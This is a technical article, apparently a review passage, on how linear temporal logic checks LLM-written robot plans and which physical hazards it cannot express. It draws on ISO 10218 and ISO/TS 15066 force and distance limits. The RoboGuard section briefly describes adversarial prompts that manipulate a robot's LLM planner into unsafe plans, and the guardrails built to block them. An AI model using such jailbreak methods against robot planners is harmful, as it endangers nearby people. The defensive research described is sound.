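# Expressiveness limits of linear temporal logic for physical robot hazards

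## How linear temporal logic checks a language model's robot plan

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating rules about the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Roboticists adopted it later because many robot instructions concern order, such as "do not enter the kitchen before the bathroom" or "close the fridge if you have opened it". Since about 2023, LTL has also been used to check robot plans written by large language models. A model can turn a plain English instruction into a list of robot commands, but the list may be wrong, or a hostile user may have influenced it. A separate program, the checker, compares the list with LTL rules and accepts or rejects it before the robot moves.

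LTL has no measure of time and no arithmetic. Its rules refer to statements that are true or false at each step, and in most checkers for language-model plans those statements name commands, places and the states of objects. Many dangers of a moving robot depend instead on its force, its speed, its distance from people and how long its actions take. Whoever writes the safety rules for such a robot has to know which dangers LTL can express and what drawbacks a more expressive logic would have.

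*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, each tied to the state in which the agent takes it. A safety property is a temporal-logic formula over statements drawn from that sequence. The work consists of writing the formula, checking whether the plan satisfies it, and responding if it does not.

Take a mobile arm, that is, a robot arm on a wheeled base, which fetches a part for a worker. The language model proposes four commands:

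goto(bench), pick(part), goto(worker), handover(part)

The arm also carries a powered screwdriver, which is running when the plan begins. The workshop has a rule that the arm must never hand anything over before the tool is off.

### Symbols, words and formulas

An atomic proposition, or symbol for short, is a basic statement that is true or false at each step. The labelling is the rule that settles which symbols are true when. The plainest labelling for the mobile arm makes one symbol true at each step, namely the command issued there. Such a command symbol consists of the command's name and its discrete arguments, with no physical quantity. Applied to the plan, the labelling yields a word, which is a sequence of sets of true symbols:

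{goto(bench)}, {pick(part)}, {goto(worker)}, {handover(part)}

Each set here has one member. A checker with access to the state of the world could add more, such as "the gripper is closed" from the second step on. Either way, the truth of an LTL formula depends only on the word.

The grammar is short. A formula is a symbol p, or it combines smaller formulas φ and ψ as ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), X φ (next) or φ U ψ (until). "Or" and "implies" follow from "not" and "and" in the usual way. Pnueli's logic concerns infinite sequences, whereas a robot plan stops, so the version that fits is the one that De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define for finite sequences. Number the steps of the word from 0 to last. Then, at step i:

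- a symbol p holds if p belongs to the set at step i;
- X φ holds if there is a step i+1 and φ holds there;
- φ U ψ holds if ψ holds at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ last, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j;
- F φ (eventually) abbreviates "true U φ", so φ holds now or at some later step;
- G φ (always) abbreviates ¬F¬φ, so φ holds from now to the last step.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

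Some formulas behave differently because a plan ends. X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because no next step exists. As De Giacomo and Vardi point out, nesting "always" directly around "eventually" also loses its usual meaning. Over an infinite run, G F docked requires the robot to keep returning to its dock, but over a finite plan it requires only that the robot be docked at the last step. Conditional rules keep their usual meaning, so G(opened → F closed) still requires that every opening have a closing at the same step or later.

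Software can hide this difference. The operators in Spot, a widely used library for turning formulas into automata, work over infinite words, as Spot's *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* explains. To handle finite semantics, Spot uses an extra symbol, alive, which is true at first and at some point becomes false for good. Spot rewrites the formula so that every operator has to be satisfied while alive is true. A rule-writer who skips this step may be checking a different rule from the one intended.

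### Running the handover rule

The natural operator for "never hand over before the tool is off" is "until", and it comes in two strengths. The formula

¬handover(part) U switch_off(tool)

forbids a handover before the switch-off, but it also requires the switch-off to happen. It would reject a plan in which the arm merely drives to the bench and stops. Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, a planner for drones and tabletop arms, use this strong form for "Don't visit the black room before the orange room". It does no harm there, since the task includes a visit to the orange room anyway. For the workshop the weak until, written W, is the better choice. φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ: either the strong version holds, or φ holds to the end. The rule becomes

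¬handover(part) W switch_off(tool)

To check whether a word satisfies the formula, software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the word one set of symbols at a time. The automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, a table giving the next state for each state and each possible set of symbols, and a list of accepting states. It accepts a word if it is in an accepting state when the word ends. Every LTL formula over finite words has an equivalent deterministic automaton, one with exactly one next state in each case. *DeepDFA* (2026) relies on this result to build such rules into neural networks.

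Each state of the automaton represents what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy. The automaton starts in *waiting*, where the whole rule still applies, and a step with neither switch_off(tool) nor the handover leaves it there. A step with switch_off(tool) moves it to *released*, where nothing remains to be satisfied. A step with the handover but not the switch-off moves it to *broken*, where no continuation can repair the plan. Once in *released* or *broken*, the automaton stays there. Both *waiting* and *released* are accepting states.

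| Step | Command | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goto(bench) | waiting |
| 1 | pick(part) | waiting |
| 2 | goto(worker) | waiting |
| 3 | handover(part) | broken |

The checker rejects the plan at the fourth command, before the robot has carried out the first. Suppose the language model revises the plan to put switch_off(tool) after pick(part). The automaton now stays in *waiting* for two steps, moves to *released* at the third, and remains there through the drive and the handover, so the checker accepts the plan.

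If the rule had used the strong until, the table would be the same except that *waiting* would not be an accepting state. A plan with neither a switch-off nor a handover would then fail, but only at its end.

The example also shows how a rule can be correctly checked and still too weak. Because *released* is permanent, the checker accepts a plan that switches the tool off, switches it on again and then hands over the part. The rule had only the first switch-off in view. A second formula closes the gap:

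G(switch_on(tool) → (¬handover(part) W switch_off(tool)))

In the combined automaton, switch_on(tool) leads from *released* back to *waiting*. LTL can easily express this kind of repair because only a constraint on order was missing. However, switch_off(tool) is true at the step where the command appears in the plan, while the screwdriver itself may take some time to stop turning, and no arrangement of these symbols can express how long.

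Real rule sets produce much larger automata, but the reading procedure is the same. In the drone tasks that Wu and colleagues built, with up to five constraints each, the automata averaged 354 states and about 21,000 transitions.

### RoboGuard

RoboGuard is a good representative of such checkers. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues designed it for robots whose planner may be mistaken or attacked by its own user (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). The journal version appeared under the same title in IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters (2026).

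The operator sets up RoboGuard in advance with general safety rules in English and a description of the robot. These rules do not mention particular rooms or objects, so RoboGuard uses a second language model to work out what they imply in the robot's current surroundings. The designers shield this model from the user's messages, so an attacker who has manipulated the planner into producing a harmful plan has no direct way to make the second model write a lenient rule. The second model writes the rules as LTL formulas over symbols that pair a command with a place. A typical formula is G(!goto(region_1)), which means that the robot must never go to region 1. The exclamation mark means "not".

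After this point, no language model takes part in the decision. Software converts the formulas into an automaton, which reads the proposed plan command by command, as in the handover example. RoboGuard is also designed to keep the parts of a rejected request that the rules allow. This makes it close to synthesis, which means computing a plan that satisfies a formula.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested the system on seven harmful behaviours in three kinds of environment, using adversarial prompts meant to make the planner produce unsafe plans. In simulation, the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed fell from 92.3% to 2.3%. On a real Jackal, a small wheeled ground vehicle, it fell from 100% to 0%.

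That is a large effect, and it was measured under deliberate attack, which is a harder test than ordinary planner error. The symbols in these rules stand for commands and places, so a rule can stop a robot from doing something in the wrong place or at the wrong point in a sequence. The percentages don't show whether such a rule would help with an arm that presses too hard on a worker's hand.

### Three relatives

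Several other systems use the automaton in much the same way, differing mainly in who writes the formula and what happens after a violation.

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues have a human designer state the constraints in English, a language model translate them into LTL, and an expert check the result. The automaton then follows the robot's progress and blocks any action that would break a constraint. When an action is blocked, the planner receives an explanation and tries again. Yang and colleagues tested Safety Chip on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints on each. The safety rate was 100% with expert-checked formulas. Without the expert check, it was 84% in the room-navigation tests and 94% in the object-handling tests. A planner that only had the constraints in its prompt had a safety rate of 56% in both.

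The gap between prompting and checking widened on a real Spot robot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics. The prompted planner's safety rate was 75% with fewer than five constraints and zero with more than five, while the checked planner's stayed at 100%. The symbols in the simulated tests recorded where the robot was and whether an object was switched on, open, grabbed, touched, or on or inside something else, but none represented a quantity.

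SELP acts earlier, while the language model is still writing the plan. Its labelling maps each state of the robot to a set of symbols. When the model proposes a step from which the automaton could no longer reach an accepting state, SELP sets that step's probability to zero, so the model has to choose another. Wu and colleagues guard against mistranslated rules by generating many candidate formulas for each command and keeping the largest group of logically equivalent ones. They report safety rates of 95.2% for drone navigation and 93.6% for moving blocks on a table, compared with 37.6% and 30.8% for GPT-4 on its own. A plan counts as "safe" here if it satisfies the task specification, which is a narrower meaning than the everyday one.

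Wu and colleagues also wanted fast plans. The logic did not help with this, so they trained the planner on examples of fast plans. In their opening illustration, two drone flights satisfy the same formula, although one takes 360 seconds and the other takes 552.

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses one language model to act and another to generate rules from completed runs. The rules have the form G(situation → X action), where the action part requires or forbids a particular action. One rule learned in the game Minecraft forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one. On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%.

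This mostly improves competence, and the learned rules should not count as safety rules, because the software deletes any rule that the acting model runs up against too often. Gokhale and colleagues found that household tasks failed most often because the symbols were not expressive enough. The software treated each object as a separate item, so a simple goal such as placing four plates in four boxes, at least one in each, had 24 solutions, and a formula covering them all was too complicated for the model to write. A clumsy formula for that goal does exist, but for force or elapsed time, the word may contain nothing for a formula to refer to.

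### What the guarantee covers

A theorem guarantees that the plan RoboGuard releases complies with the written formula. Such a guarantee is the main advantage of a formal method over asking a second language model to judge the plan. The theorem does not guarantee that the formula captures the safety rule, or that the rule captures the danger. The 2.3% of unsafe plans that still ran in simulation are consistent with this limit. If the software works as proved, those plans satisfied their formulas, and the fault lay in the formulas or in the information about the site on which they were based.

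Other work limits its guarantees in the same way. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that computes a plan from an LTL formula instead of checking a finished one. The plan's claimed correctness is relative to the translated formula, the matching of words with real objects, and the modelled actions, and "successful physical execution is a further requirement". Yang and colleagues likewise assume that the labelling and the model of what each action does are perfect, and they assumed no mechanical failure in the trials with Spot.

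Ravichandran and colleagues also caution that LTL may not suit cases where system dynamics (how position, speed and force change as the machine moves) are critical. Several of the same researchers have since called for layered guardrails that take account of context (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond alignment*).

*Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) uses LTL to help a humanoid robot recover from a push. Software computes a strategy from LTL rules, and the strategy selects a recovery step from a finite set. A separate optimiser then works out the foot's path, the timing, and whether the robot can physically perform the motion. Many motions correspond to the same step, and the LTL strategy provides no basis for choosing among them. The paper therefore turns to signal temporal logic, whose formulas refer directly to quantities that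 change over time.

The mobile arm's last command, handover(part), may also stand for either offering a part slowly to an open palm or driving it into the worker's ribs. The automaton moves to the same state in both cases.

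## Listing the hazards as quantities, limits and times

A rule can distinguish a gentle handover from a blow to the ribs only if someone has stated in numbers what makes the blow dangerous. Engineers who install industrial robots already do this, using as their main reference ISO 10218, a two-part standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that combine a robot with its tools, workpieces and program. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025.

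Most of the numbers come from ISO/TS 15066, which ISO published in 2016 for workplaces that people and robots share. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts. The formula for a safe distance is now in a binding annex. The values of the contact limits for 29 regions of the body are unchanged. These limits are in an annex that only gives guidance, although the main text refers integrators to it.

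This standard only partly covers the mobile arm. Part 2 counts an arm on a mobile platform as an industrial robot, but it does not cover hazards from the platform's driving. It also excludes household robots and any place open to the public. A rule-writer can still use the figures for such robots, but ISO set them for working adults, not for children or frail people.

An integrator begins with a risk assessment, working out how each task that people do around the robot could lead to harm. Part 2 lists 22 kinds of task, from commissioning to disposal. For each hazard, the engineer then determines which physical quantity matters, what its limit is and when the limit applies.

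In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) call a state unsafe if the distance between person and robot is zero and the estimated collision force exceeds the limit for that part of the body. They then had a simulated worker search for movements that lead to such a state. In six simulated workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw, the guided search missed the flaw in one run out of 60, and random movement missed it in seven. This kind of search matters because a hazard has to be identified before anyone can write a formula for it.

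### Contact force and pressure

A handover brings the arm within touching distance of the worker, so a rule against all contact would be impractical. ISO/TS 15066 instead limits how hard the contact may be. The limits are set at the onset of pain and vary by body part. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's limit for sustained pressing as 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, for the chest and for the hands and fingers. The limit for the face is 65 N.

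Pressure, which is force divided by contact area, has a separate limit because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat palm at the same force. The limit for the face is 110 N/cm². *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* shows how an engineer checks both force and pressure. The researchers capped the torque at the arm's joints at 25 Nm, which gives a force of about 31 N at a distance of 0.8 m from the joint. Over an assumed contact area of 4 cm², that force produces a pressure of about 8 N/cm². Both figures are well below the limits for the face.

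The limits also depend on whether the robot strikes the body or clamps it. In an impact, which the standard calls transient contact, the body part can recoil, and the force rises and falls quickly. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, a bench or other object prevents recoil, and the force persists. For the hand, the impact limit is 280 N, twice the clamping limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies both limits to a single collision, allowing 280 N during the first 0.5 s after impact and 140 N from then on. A force of 200 N is therefore acceptable 0.2 s after contact begins but not at 0.8 s, so a rule about force on the hand must also account for the time since contact began.

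Suppose, however, that the arm pins a worker's hand to the bench and springs back after a tenth of a second. The hand could not recoil, which suggests clamping, but the contact was brief, which suggests an impact. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, note that the specification defines the two kinds of contact partly by recoil and partly by duration, so this case could fall under either limit. They found that a 2020 draft of the new edition did not fully resolve the problem. Whoever writes a formula has to choose one limit, and the cautious choice is 140 N.

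A check that runs before the robot moves has no force to measure, so it has to predict one. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses joined by a spring:

F = v √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

Here v is the relative speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_h is its effective mass, and m_r is half the mass of the robot's moving links, plus the mass of its load. The stiffness and effective mass are 75 N/mm and 0.6 kg for a hand, and 25 N/mm and 40 kg for a chest.

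Solving the equation for v turns a force limit into a speed limit. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues did this in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) for a 24 kg arm that strikes the chest over an area of 1 cm². The pressure limit for a chest impact is 240 N/cm², so the force can be at most 240 N and the speed at most 0.50 m/s. They ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to be safe.

Such predictions can be badly wrong. Kirschner and colleagues treated a trapped hand as immovable and used the formula to choose speeds for four commercial arms that should keep the force on the hand within 280 N. They measured forces from 228 N to 427 N. At the same speed, one arm produced 427 N near the centre of its test area and 292 N farther out. For contact with a worker's back, the formula usually predicted too much force.

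A covering on the robot also changes how fast it can move within the limits. In the clamping tests in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, an arm with a pressure-sensing skin wired to its emergency stop could do so at 0.45 m/s, whereas the formula allowed only 0.13 m/s. A speed limit is therefore an uncertain substitute for a force limit. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

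*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary, because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. In the paper's tests on 112 people, pain thresholds differed between men and women in some parts of the body. A rule-writer still needs a number, and 140 N is defensible, but a reading of 139 N does not show that the worker felt no pain.

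### The protective separation distance

While the arm is still driving towards the worker, no contact is necessary, and the simplest protection is distance. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before a person who is walking towards it reaches it. The standard gives it as a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops;
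- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake;
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance;
- C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it;
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position;
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Suppose the mobile arm approaches the worker at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react, and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s over 0.15 m. The worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption in the safety standards. The intrusion allowance and the two uncertainties total 0.2 m. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for an arm that travels at 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, with a braking time of 0.075 s.

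| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.175 = 0.28 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.009 m |
| Allowance and uncertainties | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | 1.09 m | about 0.51 m |

More than half of the 1.09 m comes from the worker's walking. Better brakes help mainly by giving the worker less time to walk.

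The safe distance depends on the speed, so no single figure serves well. A fixed limit of 1.09 m would stop a slow arm that poses no danger, and a fixed limit of 0.51 m would let a fast arm hit someone. For this arm, with v in metres per second, the relation is

S = 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

The same relation gives the highest safe speed at a given distance. With the worker 0.8 m away, the arm may approach at up to about 0.65 m/s. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021) rearrange the standard's formula this way and recompute the speed limit as the person moves. They restrict only the part of the robot's velocity that points towards the person, so an arm moving away need not slow down.

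The inputs need as much care as the formula. Svarny and colleagues calculated a distance of 1.17 m for a robot arm that travelled at 1 m/s and took 0.43 s to stop, with almost no allowance for uncertainty. Their camera tracked single points, such as the nose and wrist. When they allowed for the parts of the body and the robot arm that extend beyond those points, the distance rose to between 1.28 m and 1.38 m. Stopping distance also changes with the load and the arm's extension. For robots without a built-in function to limit stopping time or distance, Part 1 requires manufacturers to supply stopping data at 33, 66 and 100% of full speed, load and extension.

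A separation rule cannot apply throughout a handover. Even for an arm that barely moves, the formula gives a minimum distance of 0.36 m, so the arm would stop before it reached the worker's hand. At some point the rule has to switch from limiting distance to limiting force. In the best-performing arrangement that Svarny and colleagues tried, the arm ran at full speed until a person came within about 1.3 m, then slowed to 0.42 m/s, a speed at which they considered contact acceptable. It stopped only if the person's head came within 0.6 m, because they read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding a moving robot to touch the head at all. That reading is stricter than the 65 N limit for the face, and safer for an arm that carries a screwdriver.

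### Eight hazards for the mobile arm

Some hazards need limits that the standard does not supply. If the gripper stays closed after the worker takes hold of the part, the two pull against each other, so the gripper should open within a set time. Harm can also build up slowly. A worker who guides a vibrating arm by hand may not be harmed in any one minute but still receive too much vibration over a shift. ISO refers to separate standards for vibration and for hot surfaces.

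Acceleration can tip the robot over or spill its load. Part 2 has requirements on stability and falling objects, according to the list of clauses in the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Part 2 does not cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. The acceleration limit depends on the load, so the rule-writer has to find it by testing.

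Limits can also conflict. Suppose the arm carries an open tin of cutting fluid, which spills if the acceleration exceeds 1.5 m/s². The braking in the worked example is about 3.3 m/s². To avoid a spill, the arm needs 0.67 s and 0.33 m to stop from full speed. The worker keeps walking during that time, and the required separation distance grows from 1.09 m to 1.86 m. Most workshops would rather accept a spill than the larger distance, in which case the spill rule needs an exception for emergency stops.

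The table lists eight hazards for the mobile arm. "Standard" marks a limit from ISO 10218 or ISO/TS 15066, and "invented" marks one chosen here for illustration.

| Hazard | Quantity | Limit | Time pattern | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Order of switch-off and handover | No handover while the tool is on | Switch-off comes first, and again after every switch-on | Invented |
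| Forbidden place | Position of the robot | Outside the paint store | At every moment | Invented |
| Excess force | Contact force on the hand | 280 N, then 140 N | First 0.5 s of contact, then for as long as it lasts | Standard |
| Excess speed near a person | Speed of the arm | 0.25 m/s | Whenever a person is within 1.5 m | Speed: the standard's "reduced speed"; its use here and the 1.5 m: invented |
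| Too small a distance | Distance from arm to person | 1.09 m at 1.0 m/s, 0.51 m at 0.25 m/s | At every moment of the approach, until the force limit takes over | Formula and walking speed: standard; robot data and allowances: invented |
| Missed deadline | Time from the worker's grasp to the gripper's release | 2 s | After every grasp | Invented |
| Accumulated exposure | Total time spent guiding the vibrating arm by hand | 30 minutes | Running total over a shift | Invented |
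| Spill or tipping | Acceleration of the load | 1.5 m/s² | Whenever the arm carries an open container, except in an emergency stop | Invented |

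## Testing whether a hazard can be stated in command symbols

Of these eight hazards, LTL over command symbols can fully express only the wrong order of switch-off and handover. A rule-writer can discover this without trying any formulas, by imagining a safe execution and an unsafe one and comparing the words they produce. If the words are identical, no LTL formula accepts the safe execution and rejects the unsafe one.

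### The same-word test

Suppose the mobile arm carries out one plan on two different days:

{goto(bench)}, {pick(part)}, {switch_off(tool)}, {goto(worker)}, {handover(part)}

On Monday the robot presses the part into the worker's palm with 30 N, and on Tuesday with 300 N, which is above both limits for the hand. The labelling makes handover(part) true whatever the force, so both days produce the word above.

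Induction on the structure of the formula proves that every LTL formula has the same truth value at step i of Monday's word as at step i of Tuesday's, so no LTL formula can distinguish the two days.

- A symbol p holds at step i if p belongs to the set there, and the two sets are the same.
- The truth of ¬φ or φ ∧ ψ at step i depends only on the truth of φ and ψ at step i, on which the two days already agree.
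- The truth of X φ depends on whether step i+1 exists and whether φ holds there. The words have the same length and agree on φ.
- The truth of φ U ψ depends on the truth of φ and ψ from step i to the last step, and the words agree on all of these.

The other operators are abbreviations, so they need no separate treatment. At step 0, then, either both days satisfy the formula or neither does. This holds for any formula, however long, and whether the check runs before or during the motion, as long as the checker reads the same symbols.

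*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) gives a general form of this test. It treats a task as a set T of complete executions and uses a function c that keeps only part of each execution. The task is "well-posed" under c if c⁻¹(c(T)) = T. For a safety rule, T is the set of safe executions and c keeps only what the command symbols record. If an unsafe execution produces the same symbols as a safe one, the symbols cannot express the rule.

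One of their examples is a robot without sensors that starts in an unknown cell of a ten-cell corridor and has to visit the leftmost cell. The formula for this task is F cell_1 if the symbols stand for the robot's position. No formula exists if they stand for its commands, left and right, because a robot that starts in the leftmost cell and one that starts next to it may both issue only "right", and only the first has visited the leftmost cell.

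Position symbols are not always better, however. In another example, the robot's sensor sometimes reports a distance with the wrong sign. A formula over sensor readings can easily state that a wrong reading occurred, but a formula over positions cannot. The rule-writer therefore has to choose symbols for each hazard separately.

The table applies the test to the mobile arm. Each row describes two executions that differ in the quantity that makes the hazard dangerous.

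| Hazard | Safe execution | Unsafe execution | Words over command symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Switch-off, then handover | Handover, then switch-off | Different |
| Forbidden place | goto(worker) by a route around the paint store | goto(worker) by a route through it | Same |
| Excess force | handover(part) at 30 N | handover(part) at 300 N | Same |
| Excess speed near a person | Last metre of goto(worker) at 0.2 m/s | Last metre at 0.8 m/s | Same |
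| Too small a distance | Arm at 0.25 m/s passes 0.6 m from a person | Arm at 0.25 m/s passes 0.4 m from a person | Same |
| Missed deadline | Gripper opens 1 s after the worker's grasp | Gripper opens 5 s after the grasp | Same |
| Accumulated exposure | Worker guides the arm for 20 minutes | Worker guides the arm for 45 minutes | Same |
| Spill or tipping | Open tin accelerates at 1.0 m/s² | Open tin accelerates at 3.0 m/s² | Same |

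The forbidden place is a borderline case. LTL can ban the command goto(paint_store), just as RoboGuard's formulas ban regions. But goto(worker) specifies only a destination, and the navigation software may route the robot through the paint store.

A pair of executions counts only if the robot can produce both. If a cap on joint torque keeps the arm from pushing harder than about 31 N, the 300 N handover cannot occur, and the rule-writer needs no formula for it. The torque cap then provides the protection, and someone has to verify it.

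### Missing symbols, no clock and no margin

Command symbols fall short for different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

For force, speed, distance and acceleration, the cause is a missing symbol. The robot's software may have the force reading, but the labelling leaves it out of the word. A threshold symbol such as "contact force is above 280 N" would be true on Tuesday and false on Monday, so the two days' words would differ. The route through the paint store also needs a symbol, for the robot's position along the way.

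Even if the labelling includes the worker's grasp and the opening of the gripper, LTL cannot express the deadline. The word contains {grasp}, {open} whether one second or five seconds passed between them. An LTL formula can require that the gripper open after the grasp, or at the next step, but a step in a plan has no fixed duration. Metric temporal logics add a clock by attaching time intervals to the operators.

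The third problem, the lack of a margin, remains even when the symbols are right. Suppose two planned handovers have predicted forces of 30 N and 279 N. Neither makes "contact force is above 280 N" true, so both pass, and if the predictions are accurate, both verdicts are correct. The same-word test doesn't reveal this problem, because both executions are safe. But Kirschner and colleagues found through measurements that force predictions can be badly wrong, so an engineer would want to know that the second plan has only 1 N to spare. A yes-or-no verdict omits this margin, while signal temporal logic gives it as a number called the robustness.

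### A rule that the operators cannot express

If the words differ, a formula may exist, but it is not guaranteed to. Suppose the bench has a grinder with a single button that toggles it on and off. The grinder is off when the plan begins and must be off when the plan ends, so the number of presses must be even. A plan with two presses and a plan with three produce different words, so the same-word test does not rule out a formula. But no LTL formula over the symbol press(button) accepts exactly the plans with an even number of presses.

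The reason comes from a theorem in Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983). The theorem concerns infinite sequences in which a symbol is true for the first i steps, false for one step, and true from then on. A formula with n next operators has the same truth value on all such sequences with i greater than n. By the same argument, such a formula has the same truth value on every finite plan that consists only of presses and has more than n of them.

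Induction on the formula proves this too. After its first step, a plan of k presses is the same as a plan of k − 1 presses. Each X therefore shortens the plan by one, and n of them cannot reach the end of a plan with more than n presses. The "until" formula φ U ψ holds on k presses exactly when ψ holds there, or when φ holds there and φ U ψ holds on k − 1 presses. Once k − 1 is greater than n, the values of φ and ψ no longer change as k grows. If ψ is true, φ U ψ is true for both k − 1 and k, and if φ and ψ are both false, it is false for both. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same value for k as for k − 1. The formula therefore has the same truth value on plans with n+1 and n+2 presses, although one leaves the grinder on and the other leaves it off.

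Wolper had in mind programs that must check some condition at every n-th step and may check it at other steps too. On a robot, the rule might be that the arm looks for people at every second command, starting with the first. Writing p for "the arm looks", the tempting formula is

p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p)

This formula accepts only strict alternation, so it rejects an arm that looks for people at every command, even though that is safer than the rule requires. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) notes that this limit also holds for LTL over finite words.

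The automaton for the grinder rule has two states, *off* and *on*, and each press moves it from one to the other. Wilke (1999), in *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties*, calls such a cycle a counter, meaning a set of at least two distinct states that an automaton cycles through as it reads the same string repeatedly. Wilke surveys a theorem that LTL can express a rule that has a finite automaton if and only if its smallest deterministic automaton has no counter, so LTL cannot express the grinder rule.

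The screwdriver rule passes this test. Its automaton also moves from *released* to *waiting* at switch_on(tool) and back at switch_off(tool). But the string "on, off" leads to *released* from either state, so repeating it does not produce a cycle. Because these commands set the state regardless of earlier commands, the rule does not require the kind of counting that LTL cannot express.

The theorem rests on several older results. Hans Kamp showed in 1968 that temporal logic with "until" is as expressive as the first-order theory of linear order, where formulas can use "there is a step" and "for every step" and compare the order of two steps. Kamp's version also had operators for the past, which a later proof showed were unnecessary. The rules that LTL can express are also called star-free languages, which are the sets of words that can be built from finite sets by union, complement and joining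 words end to end, without an operator for unlimited repetition. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the corresponding equivalence for infinite words.

LTL can express the grinder rule with a different symbol, on(grinder), which is true at a step if the grinder is running after that step's command. For a plan with at least one step, the rule is then G F ¬on(grinder), which over a finite plan means that the grinder is off at the last step. The labelling must now count button presses, so it has to be right about the grinder's initial state and about every press. Software that counts only the robot's own commands will get the symbol wrong if a press fails to register or the worker presses the button. A sensor on the grinder avoids this during execution, but a check before execution still has to predict the grinder's state.

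Accumulated exposure needs similar treatment because something has to keep a running total. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* studies formulas that contain arithmetic. These formulas can express things that LTL cannot when they refer to a variable's value at the next step, as in "the new total is the old total plus this session". Without such references, true-or-false symbols can replace the arithmetic, and LTL is enough.

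The rule-writer could also change the language. A checker that reads automata can use the two-state machine directly. De Giacomo and Vardi propose linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which adds expressive power at "essentially no computational cost". *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives a formula in this logic for an even number of steps.

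For robot safety, this limit matters much less than the missing quantities. If a plan can contain at most ten presses, an LTL formula can list the permitted cases, though it will be long. Designers can also avoid toggles by using actions that set a definite state. In AI2-THOR, a widely used household simulator, ToggleObjectOn and ToggleObjectOff work this way despite their names.

### Banning the command

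An LTL rule can reject Tuesday's unsafe execution without distinguishing it from Monday's safe one. For example, G ¬handover(part) forbids every handover of the part, so it rejects both. Such a rule is an over-approximation, meaning that it rejects some safe executions in order to reject all the unsafe ones. Over-approximation is always possible in principle, since a checker can reject every word that has at least one unsafe execution.

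The reply is correct, but applying it would make the mobile arm nearly useless. The force limit rules out handover(part). The speed and distance limits rule out goto(worker), because the arm might approach too fast. If people walk near the bench, goto(bench) is ruled out too, and the arm can only stand still.

Bans also work poorly against hazards caused by delay. Once the worker grasps the object, the danger is that the gripper stays closed, and forbidding a command will not make it open sooner. Again, the only effective ban is the one on handovers.

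A ban makes sense where the behaviour it rules out is worth little. The rule "while carrying an open tin, never go to the worker" rules out almost nothing the workshop needs if the tin has a lid. Keeping the arm out of the paint store rules out equally little, provided that the navigation software also enforces the boundary.

The rule-writer can reduce the loss further by splitting the command. If the robot has a second command, gentle_handover(part), whose controller limits the force on the hand to 140 N, the formula can ban the ordinary handover and allow the gentle one, so the worker still gets the part. An LTL check can verify that the plan calls the right command, but not that the controller keeps the force within the limit, because the formula refers only to commands.

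### SENTINEL: safe plans and unsafe trajectories

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 with newer models) tests how often these gaps matter when language models control simulated household robots. It checks an agent at three levels: its translation of English safety rules into LTL, its plans, and the trajectories that result when a simulator carries out its actions.

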